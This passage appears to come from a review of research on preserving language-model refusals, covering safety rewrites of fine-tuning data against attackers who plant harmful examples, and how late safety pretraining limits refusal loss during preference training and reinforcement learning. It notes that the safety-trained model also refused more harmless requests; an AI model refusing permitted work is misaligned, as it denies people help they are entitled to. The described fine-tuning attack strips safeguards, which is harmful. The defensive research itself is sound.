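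Rewriting some of the ordinary fine-tuning data can make separate safety examples unnecessary. In *Data to Defense*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) have GPT-4o work cautious wording and safety advice into about 5% of the examples. From several rewritten versions, they keep those the model predicts least well, because they expect it to learn most from these, and reject any that lose more than a tenth of their helpfulness score. They report safe replies to up to 100% of harmful requests, even when an attacker had put harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The best result came from using rewritten text before, during and after the attack.

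### The last stretch of pretraining

Developers can also erode refusals during their own post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* measured refusals after each later stage of training in models that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the model that had finished pretraining on web text refused 89.5% of plain harmful requests, and the model that had finished on safety text refused 88.2%. Preference training on general helpfulness data then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points for the web-text model and 24.0 for the safety-text model. With a smaller set of preferences from human votes, the rates fell by 9.1 and 6.8 points.

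Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task had a similar effect. Both models learned the task equally well, but the web-text model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the other model's fell by 6.1. A developer who tested the two models only after supervised fine-tuning would have had no reason to prefer either.

The study also tested timing directly by training two models on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. Preference training then reduced refusal by an average of 21 points in the model trained on the safety text last, compared with 36 points in the model trained on it first. The content of the safety text also mattered. The protective text described harmful situations and included unsafe draft replies with criticism of them. Another collection, about how AI systems ought to behave, contained more refusal phrases but gave no consistent protection, so the benefit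 probably did not come from copying those phrases.

The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, and a guard model scored the two models' output as similarly harmful. The researchers tested only plain requests, so the effect on jailbreaks is unknown.

The safety text had less effect as pretraining grew longer. The same 500 million tokens reduced the loss of refusal by 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, about 3 points after 504 billion and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Using less safety text after the same pretraining also weakened the effect, which suggests that the safety text's share of the training text matters. If so, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the 1% share in the main experiment. This collection has only 219 million distinct tokens, but Maini and colleagues produced 100 billion by rewriting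 web pages.
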